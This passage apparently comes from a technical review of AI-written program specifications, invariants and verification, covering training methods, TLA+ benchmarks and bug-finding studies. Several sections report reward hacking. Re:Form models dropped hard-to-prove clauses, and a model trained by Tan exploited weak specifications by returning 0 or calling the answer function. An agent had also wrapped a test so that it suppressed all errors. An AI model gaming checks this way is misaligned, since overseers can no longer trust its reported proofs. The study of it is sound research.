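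Several independent drafts are more promising, if someone can choose between them. For at least 86% of Agarwal and colleagues' problems, at least one of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test, compared with 77.8% for the best model alone. Disagreement between drafts is a useful sign that a requirement is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence because models can share a misreading.

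Generated tests have produced the clearest gains. Misu and colleagues let three coding agents run Spec-Harness while they worked, and scored the results on tests the agents had not seen. The table shows the share of methods in two sets of 120 that had an adequate specification, by the same three-quarters standard as before.

| Agent and model | First set, without and with Spec-Harness | Second set, without and with Spec-Harness |
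|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 60% → 75% | 25% → 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% → 62% | 23% → 28% |
| VeriAct, GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% → 63% | 25% → 28% |

The gains were statistically significant for Codex on both sets and for Claude Code on the first. But stronger specifications are harder to prove, so the share of Claude Code's specifications that verified fell from 86% to 74% on the first set and from 68% to 45% on the second.

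These tests need a source of correct answers. Misu and colleagues obtained theirs by running a reference program they treated as correct. ClassInvGen also assumes the existing code is correct, and discards any invariant the code violates. In ordinary work, the only program available is often the one that needs checking. If that program is wrong, tests generated from it will treat its mistakes as correct behaviour, and a correct specification will fail them.

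The user can supply the right answers instead. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, the tool that asks users about inputs on which several candidate programs disagree. With its help, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, up from 40%. Once a user has confirmed just one answer, that [2, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 2] and nothing else, a tool can generate wrong outputs by itself. The five wrong outputs in the sorting example are enough to expose all three weak specifications.

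## Experiments that train models to produce invariants

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model writes better invariants without explanations or examples in the prompt.

Most of the experiments use small models, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. *Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) points out that developers can run such models on their own hardware, without sending their code elsewhere. Small models also have the most room to improve. Before training, the two models chosen for that paper could supply working invariants for fewer than 10% of a set of Dafny programs.

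### Fine-tuning on confirmed invariants

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Researchers take many programs and pair each one with an invariant that a verifier has confirmed. They then adjust the model's weights so that, given one of these programs, it is more likely to output the confirmed invariant. Many use LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. Researchers then test the trained model on programs that were not in the training data.

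Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to produce invariants and tested it on their Quokka benchmark. They had GPT-4o write new C programs modelled on competition programs from outside the test set, and kept the 3,589 that compiled and had no false assertions. The training answers were the invariants that the verifier UAutomizer produced while proving these programs. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the model's score only from 419 to 431 correct invariants out of 866. The model solved 7 extra programs within 60 seconds, up from 5, and still no extra programs within 500 seconds.

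Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, blame the training data. UAutomizer's invariants are correct but often very long, and one ran to 3,084 characters. They illustrate the problem with a short loop:

```
x = 0
y = 100
while y > 0:
    x = x + 3
    y = y - 5
check that x > y
```

UAutomizer's invariant for this loop is a list of 21 cases, such as "x is at least 45 and y is at least 21". A much shorter invariant is 5x + 3y = 300. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it by adding 15 to 5x and subtracting 15 from 3y. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60, and therefore greater than y.

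The equation is probably also easier to learn from. Its coefficients follow from how much the loop changes x and y, so a model that learns to find them can do the same for other loops. The numbers in the 21 cases apply only to this loop.

Pinto and colleagues started from Wei and colleagues' training programs. Their tool, WONDA, first removes redundant brackets, type conversions and conditions that are always true from each invariant. If the result is longer than 20 characters, a language model proposes four simpler versions. The verifier checks these, and WONDA keeps those that are true and imply the program's goal. This gave 7,284 examples.

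The table shows the share of correct invariants on 123 hard problems, which take UAutomizer more than 15 seconds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on raw invariants | Trained on tidied invariants | Trained on simplified invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5% | 18.7% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 29.3% | 33.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 17.1% | 24.9% | 31.4% |
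| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 45.5% |

Training on the simplified invariants gave the best results for every model, though it did not improve the smallest one. Training on raw invariants made two of the models worse, partly because they gave malformed answers more often. Qwen3-8B gained 19 points even though it was trained with LoRA, so LoRA does not explain Quokka's small gain.

Data quality is therefore a good explanation for the difference between the two studies, but it may not be the only one. The simplified set also includes several versions of some invariants and draws on the abilities of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that rewrote them. The trained models remained well behind GPT-5.2, which gave correct invariants for 72.4% of the same problems without special training.

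### Learning to annotate Dafny programs

A post on the Dafny website describes dafny-annotator, which adds missing invariants and other hints to programs. One example program finds the integer square root of N by increasing r from 0 while (r + 1)² is at most N. Dafny cannot prove this program correct until someone adds the invariant that r² is at most N. A language model proposes five hints without saying where they belong. The tool tries each one in every possible place, keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and repeats this up to five times.

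To make training examples, the developers removed the hints from finished programs one at a time, starting with the last, and had the model predict each removed hint from the program that remained. They tested the tool on 83 programs that Dafny could not verify without hints. Llama 3.1 8B solved 15.7% of them before training and 20.5% after training on 1,000 existing programs. When the developers added synthetic programs, which cost $10 to generate with GPT-4o, it solved 50.6%. Code Llama 7B rose from 6% to 39.8% with the existing programs but did not improve further when they added the synthetic ones.

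Models have difficulty correcting their mistakes, and finished programs do not show them how. King and Koutavas therefore made training examples by damaging correct invariants. Suppose a loop counts i from 0 up to n, and the invariant says that i is at most n. Changing this to "i is less than n" makes the proof fail, because i equals n after the last pass. The model receives the damaged invariant with Dafny's error message and learns to produce the original. Other training examples leave the invariant out.

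The best trained version of Gemma-4-E4B solved 50.8% of 472 programs from DafnyBench at the first attempt, compared with 8.1% before training. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 9.3% to 53.6%. Training on the damaged invariants helped when the model could revise its answers after seeing errors, and invariants with several faults made better training data than those with one.

### Assertions that faulty programs fail

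These experiments all supply the property to be proved. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, trained models to write their own properties as assertions inside Python programs. One example program merges overlapping intervals, which requires sorting them by starting point. A faulty version sorts them by end point, and an assertion just after the sorting step can catch the error before the program gives a wrong answer.

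A larger teacher model wrote the assertions for the training data. Each assertion had to hold in every test of a correct program and fail on at least 90% of the relevant mutants. The training data also included faulty programs, paired with assertions that describe what the programs should do rather than what they do.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder models on 150 problems from a different contest site.

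| Model size | Assertions hold on correct runs, before and after training | Faulty programs rejected, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28% → 44% | 17% → 78% |
| 14 billion | 52% → 65% | 20% → 77% |
| 32 billion | 63% → 81% | 26% → 68% |

The trained models wrote much stronger assertions. But the scores are based on running programs on tests rather than on proofs, and even the largest model's assertions often failed on correct code.

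### The verifier's verdict as reward

Reinforcement learning does not need model answers to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a task, the verifier checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others at the same task:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
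```

If one of four attempts passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. If all four fail, which happens often when tasks are hard, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by giving partial credit. A verifier breaks a proof into separate obligations, such as showing that an invariant holds at the start or that an array index stays in range, and reports which ones failed. The reward is the weighted share of obligations proved, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. The model has up to 20 turns and can run the verifier between submissions.

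They compared training methods on a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. The table shows the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks solved.

| Training | Adding invariants and other hints | Writing the program and its proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward only for a complete proof | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

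Partial credit made little difference when the model only had to add hints, but a large difference when it also had to write the program. Fine-tuning made this model worse, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is because finished proofs don't show which repair to try after a failure. Their scores are somewhat optimistic because, for each method, they reported the saved version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.4% of the tasks that required only hints.

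The trained model also improved in a language it had not been trained on. Its success rate at writing verified Rust programs in Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, which is good evidence that it learned more than how to do well on one benchmark.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, used a simpler method in Verus. One model invented specifications, and another tried to write programs that satisfied them. The researchers then fine-tuned the second model on the programs that Verus accepted. They did not penalise failures, because a verifier sometimes rejects a correct program. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 25.3% of a separate set of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 11.0% for the same model trained without the invented specifications.

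*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes rewarding a model for complete proofs and giving it small penalties for faulty steps. The model proves mathematical theorems, so it does not have to find program invariants.

### When the reward favours weak statements

If a model writes both the property and the proof, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write a property that requires very little. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Re:Form*, where they trained models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. When they rewarded the models for passing the verifier, the pass rate rose while the quality of the specifications kept falling, because the models had learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

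They added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The new specification must allow every input that the reference allows, and its guarantees must imply the reference's guarantees. Dafny can prove both conditions. The reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate. On 300 programs made of several interacting functions, output from their largest model (14 billion parameters) passed the verifier 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone.

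This reward can't encourage a model to do better than the reference, which in this case another language model had written. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, instead reward a specification for rejecting wrong outputs. One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. They run the program to get correct outputs, then have a language model suggest wrong ones:

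| Input | Wrong output | "At least as large as every element" | "At least as large as every element, and in the list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | accepts | accepts |

Both specifications apply only to non-empty lists, so neither rejects the last output. A specification that passes the verifier earns 0.5, plus up to 0.5 more in proportion to the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The weaker one therefore earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875. An answer earns nothing if its specification is obviously trivial, or if it changes the program or assumes what it should prove.

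Huang and colleagues tested both parts of the reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they removed the wrong outputs, the model's specifications rejected fewer errors. When they instead removed the reward for passing the verifier, the specifications rejected more errors but passed less often than before reinforcement learning. With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs on a set of harder programs, up from 18.2%, and 10.4% of its answers passed the verifier. Both scores are still low. Like ClassInvGen, the method treats the existing program as correct.

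Other studies fix the specification in advance. Ma and colleagues check that each submission contains the original specification unchanged and does not assume anything it should prove. An agent that cheats in either way scores less than one that honestly proves only part of the task. They also fix the number of obligations beforehand, so an agent gains nothing by adding trivial invariants.

When the agent only has to add hints, Ma and colleagues also use hidden tests taken from a reference proof. For the program that starts with x = 3 and repeatedly adds 7, a hidden test might check whether the agent's invariants imply that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. The invariant "x is positive" would fail this test.

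But a fixed specification may be weak. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks whose specifications it could not change, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Some of this improvement came from exploiting weak specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan found these cases by examining five tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

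Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks for faithfulness, difficulty and whether the specification gave away the answer. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. The same kind of training on these tasks reached an average reward of only 0.247, which later fell to 0.097. Training that allowed up to four attempts, with the verifier's errors shown between attempts, raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

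Wilf and colleagues checked only that the invented specifications were well formed, which gave less protection against weak ones. But they measured success on specifications from other sources, so the model could not raise its score by inventing easy ones.

### Effects on writing and repairing code

None of these experiments directly tests whether learning to state invariants makes a model write safer code. Two come close.

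Le-Anh and colleagues found that their assertions helped models judge whether a program was correct. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the smallest model's score rose from 0.236 to 0.307. They also report better repairs of faulty programs. Their training included writing new programs with assertions, but they evaluated only annotating, judging and repairing existing ones.

Ma and colleagues asked an agent to fix real bugs in Python projects and to prove a formal model of the required behaviour. After training, the share of fixes that passed the projects' own hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. In this run, a second model trained to write proofs helped the agent. In a run without that model, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend during training. The training also rewarded passing the hidden tests directly, so the proofs may not have caused the improvement.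 The agent received the specification, so the experiment did not test whether it could state the requirements itself.

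## Stating the invariants of real systems

A database or an operating system follows many rules that nobody has written down, whereas the requirement for a sorting routine fits in one sentence. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these rules invariants and describes a logic bug as a conflict between them and the software's behavior. These bugs rarely crash a program, so tools that look for crashes miss them. To state such a rule, a model has to infer it from the code, the documentation and its knowledge of similar systems.

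### How a model checker searches for a violation

A description in TLA+ lists a system's variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them. Each step, called an action, has a condition for when it can happen and a rule for what the variables become. A model checker called TLC applies every possible action to the starting state, then repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that violates an invariant, it prints the steps that led there.

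Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, print a description that an AI agent wrote of a spinlock in Asterinas, an operating system. A spinlock admits one thread at a time to some shared resource, and the other threads keep checking until it is free. In simplified form, the description is:

```
Start:     the lock is free and every thread is idle

Ask:       an idle thread becomes trying
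Acquire:   a trying or spinning thread looks at the lock
             if it is free, the thread becomes holding and the lock taken
             if it is taken, the thread becomes spinning
Release:   a holding thread becomes idle and the lock free

Invariant: at most one thread is holding
```

With two threads, there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations of values, but only 14 can occur. The lock is free and no thread holds it in 8 of these, while in the other 6 it is taken and exactly one thread holds it. TLC checks all 14 and finds no violation, though this result covers only two threads.

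A proof for any number of threads would need a stronger invariant. "At most one thread is holding" is not inductive, because it allows a state in which one thread is holding but the lock is marked free, and another thread could then acquire the lock too. The proof also needs the invariant that the lock is marked taken exactly when some thread is holding it. TLC doesn't need this addition, because its search never reaches that state. A person or a model can therefore write down just the rule that matters and have TLC check it.

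The description correctly treats "Acquire" as a single action, because the processor checks and takes the lock in one uninterruptible step. The program in Wayne's shared-counter example had no such step.

### Eleven systems and four stages

Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use TLA+ to check critical infrastructure, but describing a real system in it can take experts months or years. Cheng and colleagues built SysMoBench to test whether language models can write these descriptions. Its eleven systems range from 175 to 5,360 lines of code. Four are components of Asterinas, including the spinlock. The other seven are distributed systems or parts of them, such as ZooKeeper's leader election. Another example is the code that keeps copies of Etcd, a database for settings shared by many machines, in agreement. That code implements Raft, a published protocol in which the machines elect a leader.

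The model receives the source code and a list of what to include. For the spinlock, it must describe locking, unlocking and spinning, but should leave out details such as debugging output. The benchmark then scores the description in four stages.

| Stage | What the benchmark checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Is the description valid TLA+? | 100% if it is; otherwise at most 50%, depending on how many actions are valid by themselves |
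| Execution | Can TLC run it? | Share of actions that run without error |
| Conformance | Does it allow what the real system did in recorded runs? | Share of the code's logged actions that match |
| Invariants | Do the required properties hold in it? | Share of properties that hold |

A description that fails at syntax or execution is not tested further. For the conformance stage, Cheng and colleagues added logging to the real code to record its steps as it ran. TLC then checks whether the description allows those steps.

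Whoever adds a system to SysMoBench writes the properties for the last stage as templates, and a language model only changes the names in each template to match those in the description. For example, "in the critical section" might become "locked". The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can describe a system well enough to check other people's invariants on it, not whether the model can state invariants itself. Besides invariants, the templates include liveness properties, such as "every thread eventually releases the lock".

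Cheng and colleagues tested four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each had five attempts per system, with up to three rounds of corrections, and the best attempt counted. One agent asked the model for the description directly. Another had it translate the code statement by statement and then assembled the results. A third worked from recorded runs without the code, and none of its descriptions passed the execution stage.

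All four models described the spinlock well, scoring at least 80% on conformance and 85% on invariants. On Etcd, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the last two stages.

| Claude Sonnet 4's description | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, written directly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Etcd, written directly | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd, translated from the code | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |

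An invariant can pass model checking even when the model describes the real system poorly. In the last row, 92% of the required properties held in a description that matched only 15% of Etcd's logged actions, so the 92% is hardly evidence about Etcd itself.

Some failures were superficial syntax errors. GPT-5's direct attempt at Etcd scored 47.9% for syntax, which means that about 96% of its actions were valid by themselves but the description as a whole was not. Models also mixed in Python syntax or used mathematical symbols where TLA+ uses plain characters. Other failures were in understanding the code. Etcd has a lot of code that does not affect the protocol, such as debugging utilities, and the models often lost track of the essential logic.

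Across the systems, the directly written descriptions violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties. Many liveness failures came from missing fairness assumptions, which rule out runs where a step stays possible forever but never happens. Without one, a thread can take the lock and then do nothing forever. The low safety figure, which includes all the invariants, makes the descriptions look somewhat better than they were. An action that never runs cannot break an invariant, and in the direct attempt at Etcd only a quarter of the actions ran without error.

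Even imperfect descriptions had some use. Cheng and colleagues report that AI-written ones reproduced known bugs in five of the systems.

### The textbook in place of the code

In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, the SysMoBench team wrote that they first became suspicious after asking Claude for a TLA+ description of Etcd's version of Raft. The result passed the syntax check, ran in TLC and looked polished, but they then noticed that it had very little to do with Etcd. Claude had reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper.

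Such a description can be worse than none. The published protocol is supposed to guarantee at most one leader per term, so a model checker will probably confirm that invariant on a copy of the protocol, even if Etcd's code violates it. A reviewer who sees only "invariant holds" can't tell whether the result applies to Etcd's code.

The team found the same tendency in Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper's leader election. In one error, which Tolmach and Klaus also cite, the description kept a server's old votes, but the real code overwrites them. The description could therefore reach states that ZooKeeper never enters, and a violation found in those states would be a false alarm.

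The other error did the opposite and removed states that real servers pass through in every election. Elections proceed in numbered rounds, and a server in round 1 may receive a message from round 2. The real server first moves to round 2 and then processes the message. The model merged these two steps into one condition, so its description allowed a server to process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own. This kind of error is more dangerous for oversight, because TLC never visits the missing states and cannot find a bug in them.

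### Scores in 2026

SIGOPS published results for eleven newer models. Nearly all scored close to 100% for syntax, and execution scores ranged from 30% to 92%. The leading models averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants, but the weakest model scored 16% for invariants and Gemini 3.1 scored 81%. Scores also varied by type of system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the locks but scored only 25% overall on two of the distributed systems, Redis's version of Raft and a replication protocol called CURP.

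By then the team had a finer test of conformance. It splits each recorded run into single steps (the state before, the action and the state after), and TLC checks each step separately. This shows which action is wrong and in what circumstances, which a single score cannot do. Because the method changed, these conformance scores are not strictly comparable with the 2025 ones.

Agents that can explore the code themselves do much better. The SysMoBench team is developing one called Specula, which gets full marks for conformance and invariants on all the current tasks. The low averages for models without such tools therefore understate what AI systems could do by 2026.

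A description that gets full marks can still contain errors, because the test can't assess code that did not run while the team was recording. In one case, the recorded runs of a lock never used one of its operations, so the test could not check that operation. The descriptions also leave out detail. For example, representing a log of updates by its length and the term of its last entry hides any mistake about an entry in the middle. Full marks also don't show that a model can write invariants, since people wrote them.

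### A single bug found through a model's own invariant

In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, one developer (Erdem, 2026) reports a case where the model also wrote the invariant. A tool called attest gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a small program that uses Etcd, four recordings of its behaviour, and no properties to check. The program takes out a lease, a claim that expires unless the client keeps renewing it, and then cancels the lease. Etcd numbers its successive states. In the recordings, the cancellation returned at number 3, but the client then received a renewal confirmation with number 2.

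The model wrote a TLA+ description and its own invariant, which requires that once the lease is cancelled and the client has read a response, that response is not older than the current state. TLC found a violation after 55 states, and the run cost about 30 cents. The behaviour matched an open bug report filed after the model's training data ended.

This is an anecdote. Erdem knew about the bug and wrote the program to reproduce it, so the recordings the model saw, a few lines long, already contained the violation. Erdem also acknowledges that the model knows Etcd's interface and that a number going backwards is a well-known warning sign. The invariant also doesn't settle whether Etcd promises this behaviour, which is for its developers to decide.

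### Inferring properties of Python libraries

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with an agent that reads a Python library, proposes properties and checks them with property-based tests. The agent takes the properties from function names, comments, documentation and the way other code uses the function. It considers whether the code or the test is wrong when a test fails, and whether the test was trivial when it passes. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped a test in code that suppressed all errors. After it removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

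Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues report in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports for more than 100 popular packages. They picked 50 to review by hand, of which 56% described real bugs and 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. They then had the model score all the reports with a rubric based on this review. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% worth reporting.

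They sent five of the most interesting reports to the packages' developers.

| Package | Property the agent tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Samples from the Wald distribution are positive | Some were negative; developers accepted a fix |
| AWS Lambda Powertools | Cutting a dictionary into pieces and rejoining them gives the original | The function kept returning the first piece; developers accepted a fix |
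| CloudFormation CLI plugin | Different inputs have different hashes | All lists had the same hash; researchers submitted a fix |
| Tokenizers | The output is a valid colour code | A bracket was missing; developers accepted a fix |
| dateutil | Easter falls on a Sunday | Developers said the behaviour was intended |

These properties don't copy the code's mistakes, because they come from outside the function's body. The rule about the Wald distribution, for instance, is a fact of statistics. The agent was worse at fixing bugs. Its proposed fix for NumPy was wrong, and the researchers traced the bug to an unstable calculation and rewrote the formula.

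In the dateutil case, the agent could not infer an assumption behind the code. The function can compute Easter in the old Julian calendar, and a date that is a Sunday in that calendar falls on another weekday if someone reads it as a modern date. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

An invariant can also be good enough for finding bugs but not for use as a commitment. The property "different inputs have different hashes" is false for most hash functions, because there are more possible inputs than hashes, but it still exposed a serious bug. When used to find bugs, a false property leads to a wasted report, but as a commitment it would block correct changes to the code.

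### Inferring what the developers assumed

Many security flaws arise because a developer relied on an assumption that an attacker can make false. CREED, a tool from *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), has a model identify what each function does and infer what its developer must have assumed. The model then evaluates whether each assumption is reasonable by established security standards and under what conditions it could fail.

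Whoever wrote the payment ledger's refund function might have believed that the amount is always positive because another part of the program checks it. That belief is reasonable, but if a request can reach the function by a route that skips the check, it is wrong and CREED should report a vulnerability. A belief can also be unreasonable in itself, such as "nobody will guess the address of the refund page". In both cases, the inferred belief is a candidate invariant, which the developer can confirm, correct or enforce in the code.

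### Four ways to find logic bugs

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's December 2026 study, which compared four methods of finding the same 21 logic bugs. Developers had already fixed all of them. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression tools zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before the fix and had three runs per bug with each method, submitting up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the old and fixed versions behave differently.

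In the blind trials, the model had to infer the rules from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers gave it the invariant that the bug violates.

| Method | What happens | Found blind | Found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the code and looks for violations | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model tries to prove the code correct, and examines each step that fails | 8 | 21 |
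| Symbolic execution | An engine treats inputs as unknowns and works out which ones lead where | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | A tool feeds the program many generated inputs, with checks written by the model | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods were clearly the best, though 21 bugs are too few to rank those two against each other. Symbolic execution was credited with 13 bugs, but the model found all of them by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two.

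The methods differ in how explicit the invariant has to be. Fuzzing requires a condition that a computer can evaluate, because a logic bug produces no crash for the tool to detect. Symbolic execution needs a similar condition. An informal proof needs a statement to prove, but it can be in ordinary language. Code review needs no written invariant, and in the blind trials the invariant might exist only in the model's reasoning.

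Writing invariants in executable form therefore did not make a method better at finding these bugs. Even with the right rule supplied, fuzzing found only one bug in 21, so its main difficulty cannot have been choosing the rule. A fuzzer also has to produce an input that breaks the rule, which may be a very unusual one. A model that reads the code can reason backwards from the rule to such an input.

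The study is nonetheless good evidence for writing invariants down. Giving the model the rule in advance raised the number of bugs found from 11 to 20 in code review and from 8 to 21 in informal proofs. A model that finds nearly every violation of a stated rule but only about half the violations of unstated ones would benefit a great deal from better documentation. But the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers supplied the exact invariant that each bug violates, which indicated what kind of fault to look for. In a project's full list of invariants, most rules would have no violations.

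Newer models also need the help less. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. According to *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026), Opus 5.5 found 13, but the newer models have memorized some of these old bugs from their training data, which inflates their scores.

Memorization cannot explain everything the models found. The runs also found 316 other bugs in the same projects, of which 189 were already known or fixed. Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127 to the developers.

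### New bugs in systems that enforce rules

Anthropic also applied the methods to current software. Informal proofs exposed more than a hundred faults in the part of the Linux kernel that checks eBPF programs, small programs that users can load into the kernel. This checker is supposed to reject any program that could misuse memory. Antipov describes a fault that had been there since 2020. The checker relied on the invariant that a valid pointer is never zero. This is true of the whole 64-bit address, but the checker also applied it to comparisons of only 32 bits, which can all be zero in a valid address. It therefore allowed a dangerous memory read that an attacker could use to gain extra privileges.

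The Rust compiler is supposed to ensure that code in the language's safe subset never accesses freed memory. Claude found several dozen faults in how the compiler enforces its rules. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that breaks this guarantee because of a fault more than seven years old. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who is not a Rust expert, had developers who know the language check the example before he reported it. Other candidate faults were still waiting for such a check, which was meant to avoid flooding the maintainers with poor reports.

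For both targets, the main rule was public and precise before Claude started, so the task resembled the informed trials. Code review found flaws elsewhere that broke less formal rules. In Caliptra, an open-source hardware security module, an attacker could swap the firmware after the module checked it but before the module loaded it. The broken invariant is easy to state afterwards: the firmware that runs must be the firmware that passed the check.

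An informal proof gives no guarantee, and neither does a review that finds no problems, because no tool has checked the reasoning. By contrast, the proofs for 123 software libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) are machine-checked.

### When explicit invariants help a search

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes another system, CODE-AUGUR, in which fuzzing did much better. Its model also writes invariants as assertions in the program, but its fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to violating one. Suppose an assertion requires the shop's balance in the ledger to be at least zero. An ordinary fuzzer would not favour an input that lowers the balance from 100 to 5, because the assertion still holds. CODE-AUGUR would favour that input and try variations of it, which may push the balance below zero. A separate step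 must then assess any violation, because the model may have written a false invariant.

On two collections of security bugs, this approach found between 34% and 370% more bugs than the leading AI agents it was compared with, including ATLANTIS, which won a US government contest for automated security tools. The result does not contradict Anthropic's, since the bugs and the models were different. It suggests that an explicit invariant helps an automatic search when it can be used to guide the search as well as to check the outcome.

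## Studies of whether coding agents keep invariants as code changes

A stated invariant helps with oversight only while the code still satisfies it. Software changes constantly, and a coding agent usually starts each session without memory of the last, so a rule established in one session may not carry over to the next.

### Three parts of maintenance

Suppose the payment ledger has a proof that the total stays at 150, and an agent receives three requests.

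One change is to round refunds to whole pounds, which the agent has to do without breaking the invariant. If it rounds the amount the customer receives but not the amount the shop pays, a refund of 9.60 takes 9.60 from the shop and gives the customer 10, so the total rises to 150.40.

Another request is to accept deposits. Deposits should change the total, so the agent has to update the invariant or ask someone with the authority to update it.

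The last request is to split the refund operation into two functions, one that debits the shop and one that credits the customer. The invariant stays the same and the new code may satisfy it, but the old proof only covers a refund made in a single step, so the agent has to repair the proof.

Passing the existing tests does not fully show that the agent has done any of these. A test with a refund of 30 passes despite the rounding mistake, because 30 is already a whole number. Tests written before the service took deposits contain no deposits, so code that wrongly rejects every deposit would still pass. Tests also run the program without checking its proof.

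The studies below give only indirect evidence, because none adds an explicit invariant to a project and counts violations over many edits. The closest is *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), in which a model writes a shopping-cart module and is then told to store all money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents. After one unrelated request, the model has to print the whole module, which shows whether it kept the rule. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code as the specification changes, but it measures code quality rather than whether invariants hold.

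### Building on an agent's own changes

Most coding benchmarks start every task from code that human developers wrote. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested what happens when agents build on their own work. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice each, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from their own. Hidden tests checked each change. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

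| Starting code | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier changes | 45.6% | 33.6% |
| Agent's own earlier changes | 40.0% | 19.6% |

The first row is more informative about invariants. The developers' code passed all the earlier tests at the start, so any later failure meant the agent's change had broken something. This happened in roughly a quarter of the cases where the agent solved the new task. The agents could not see the tests, so they were in much the same position as an agent working on a project with unwritten invariants. Neither model was among the strongest of late 2026, so the best agents may do better.

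Much of the drop in the second row comes from earlier changes the agent had not completed correctly. In 68% of the attempts that started from the agent's own code, that code already failed an earlier test. For the second change in a sequence, this means the agent had not solved the first. In one project, Claude Code's first change split the input into lines and failed the hidden tests, and its second change reused that faulty logic.

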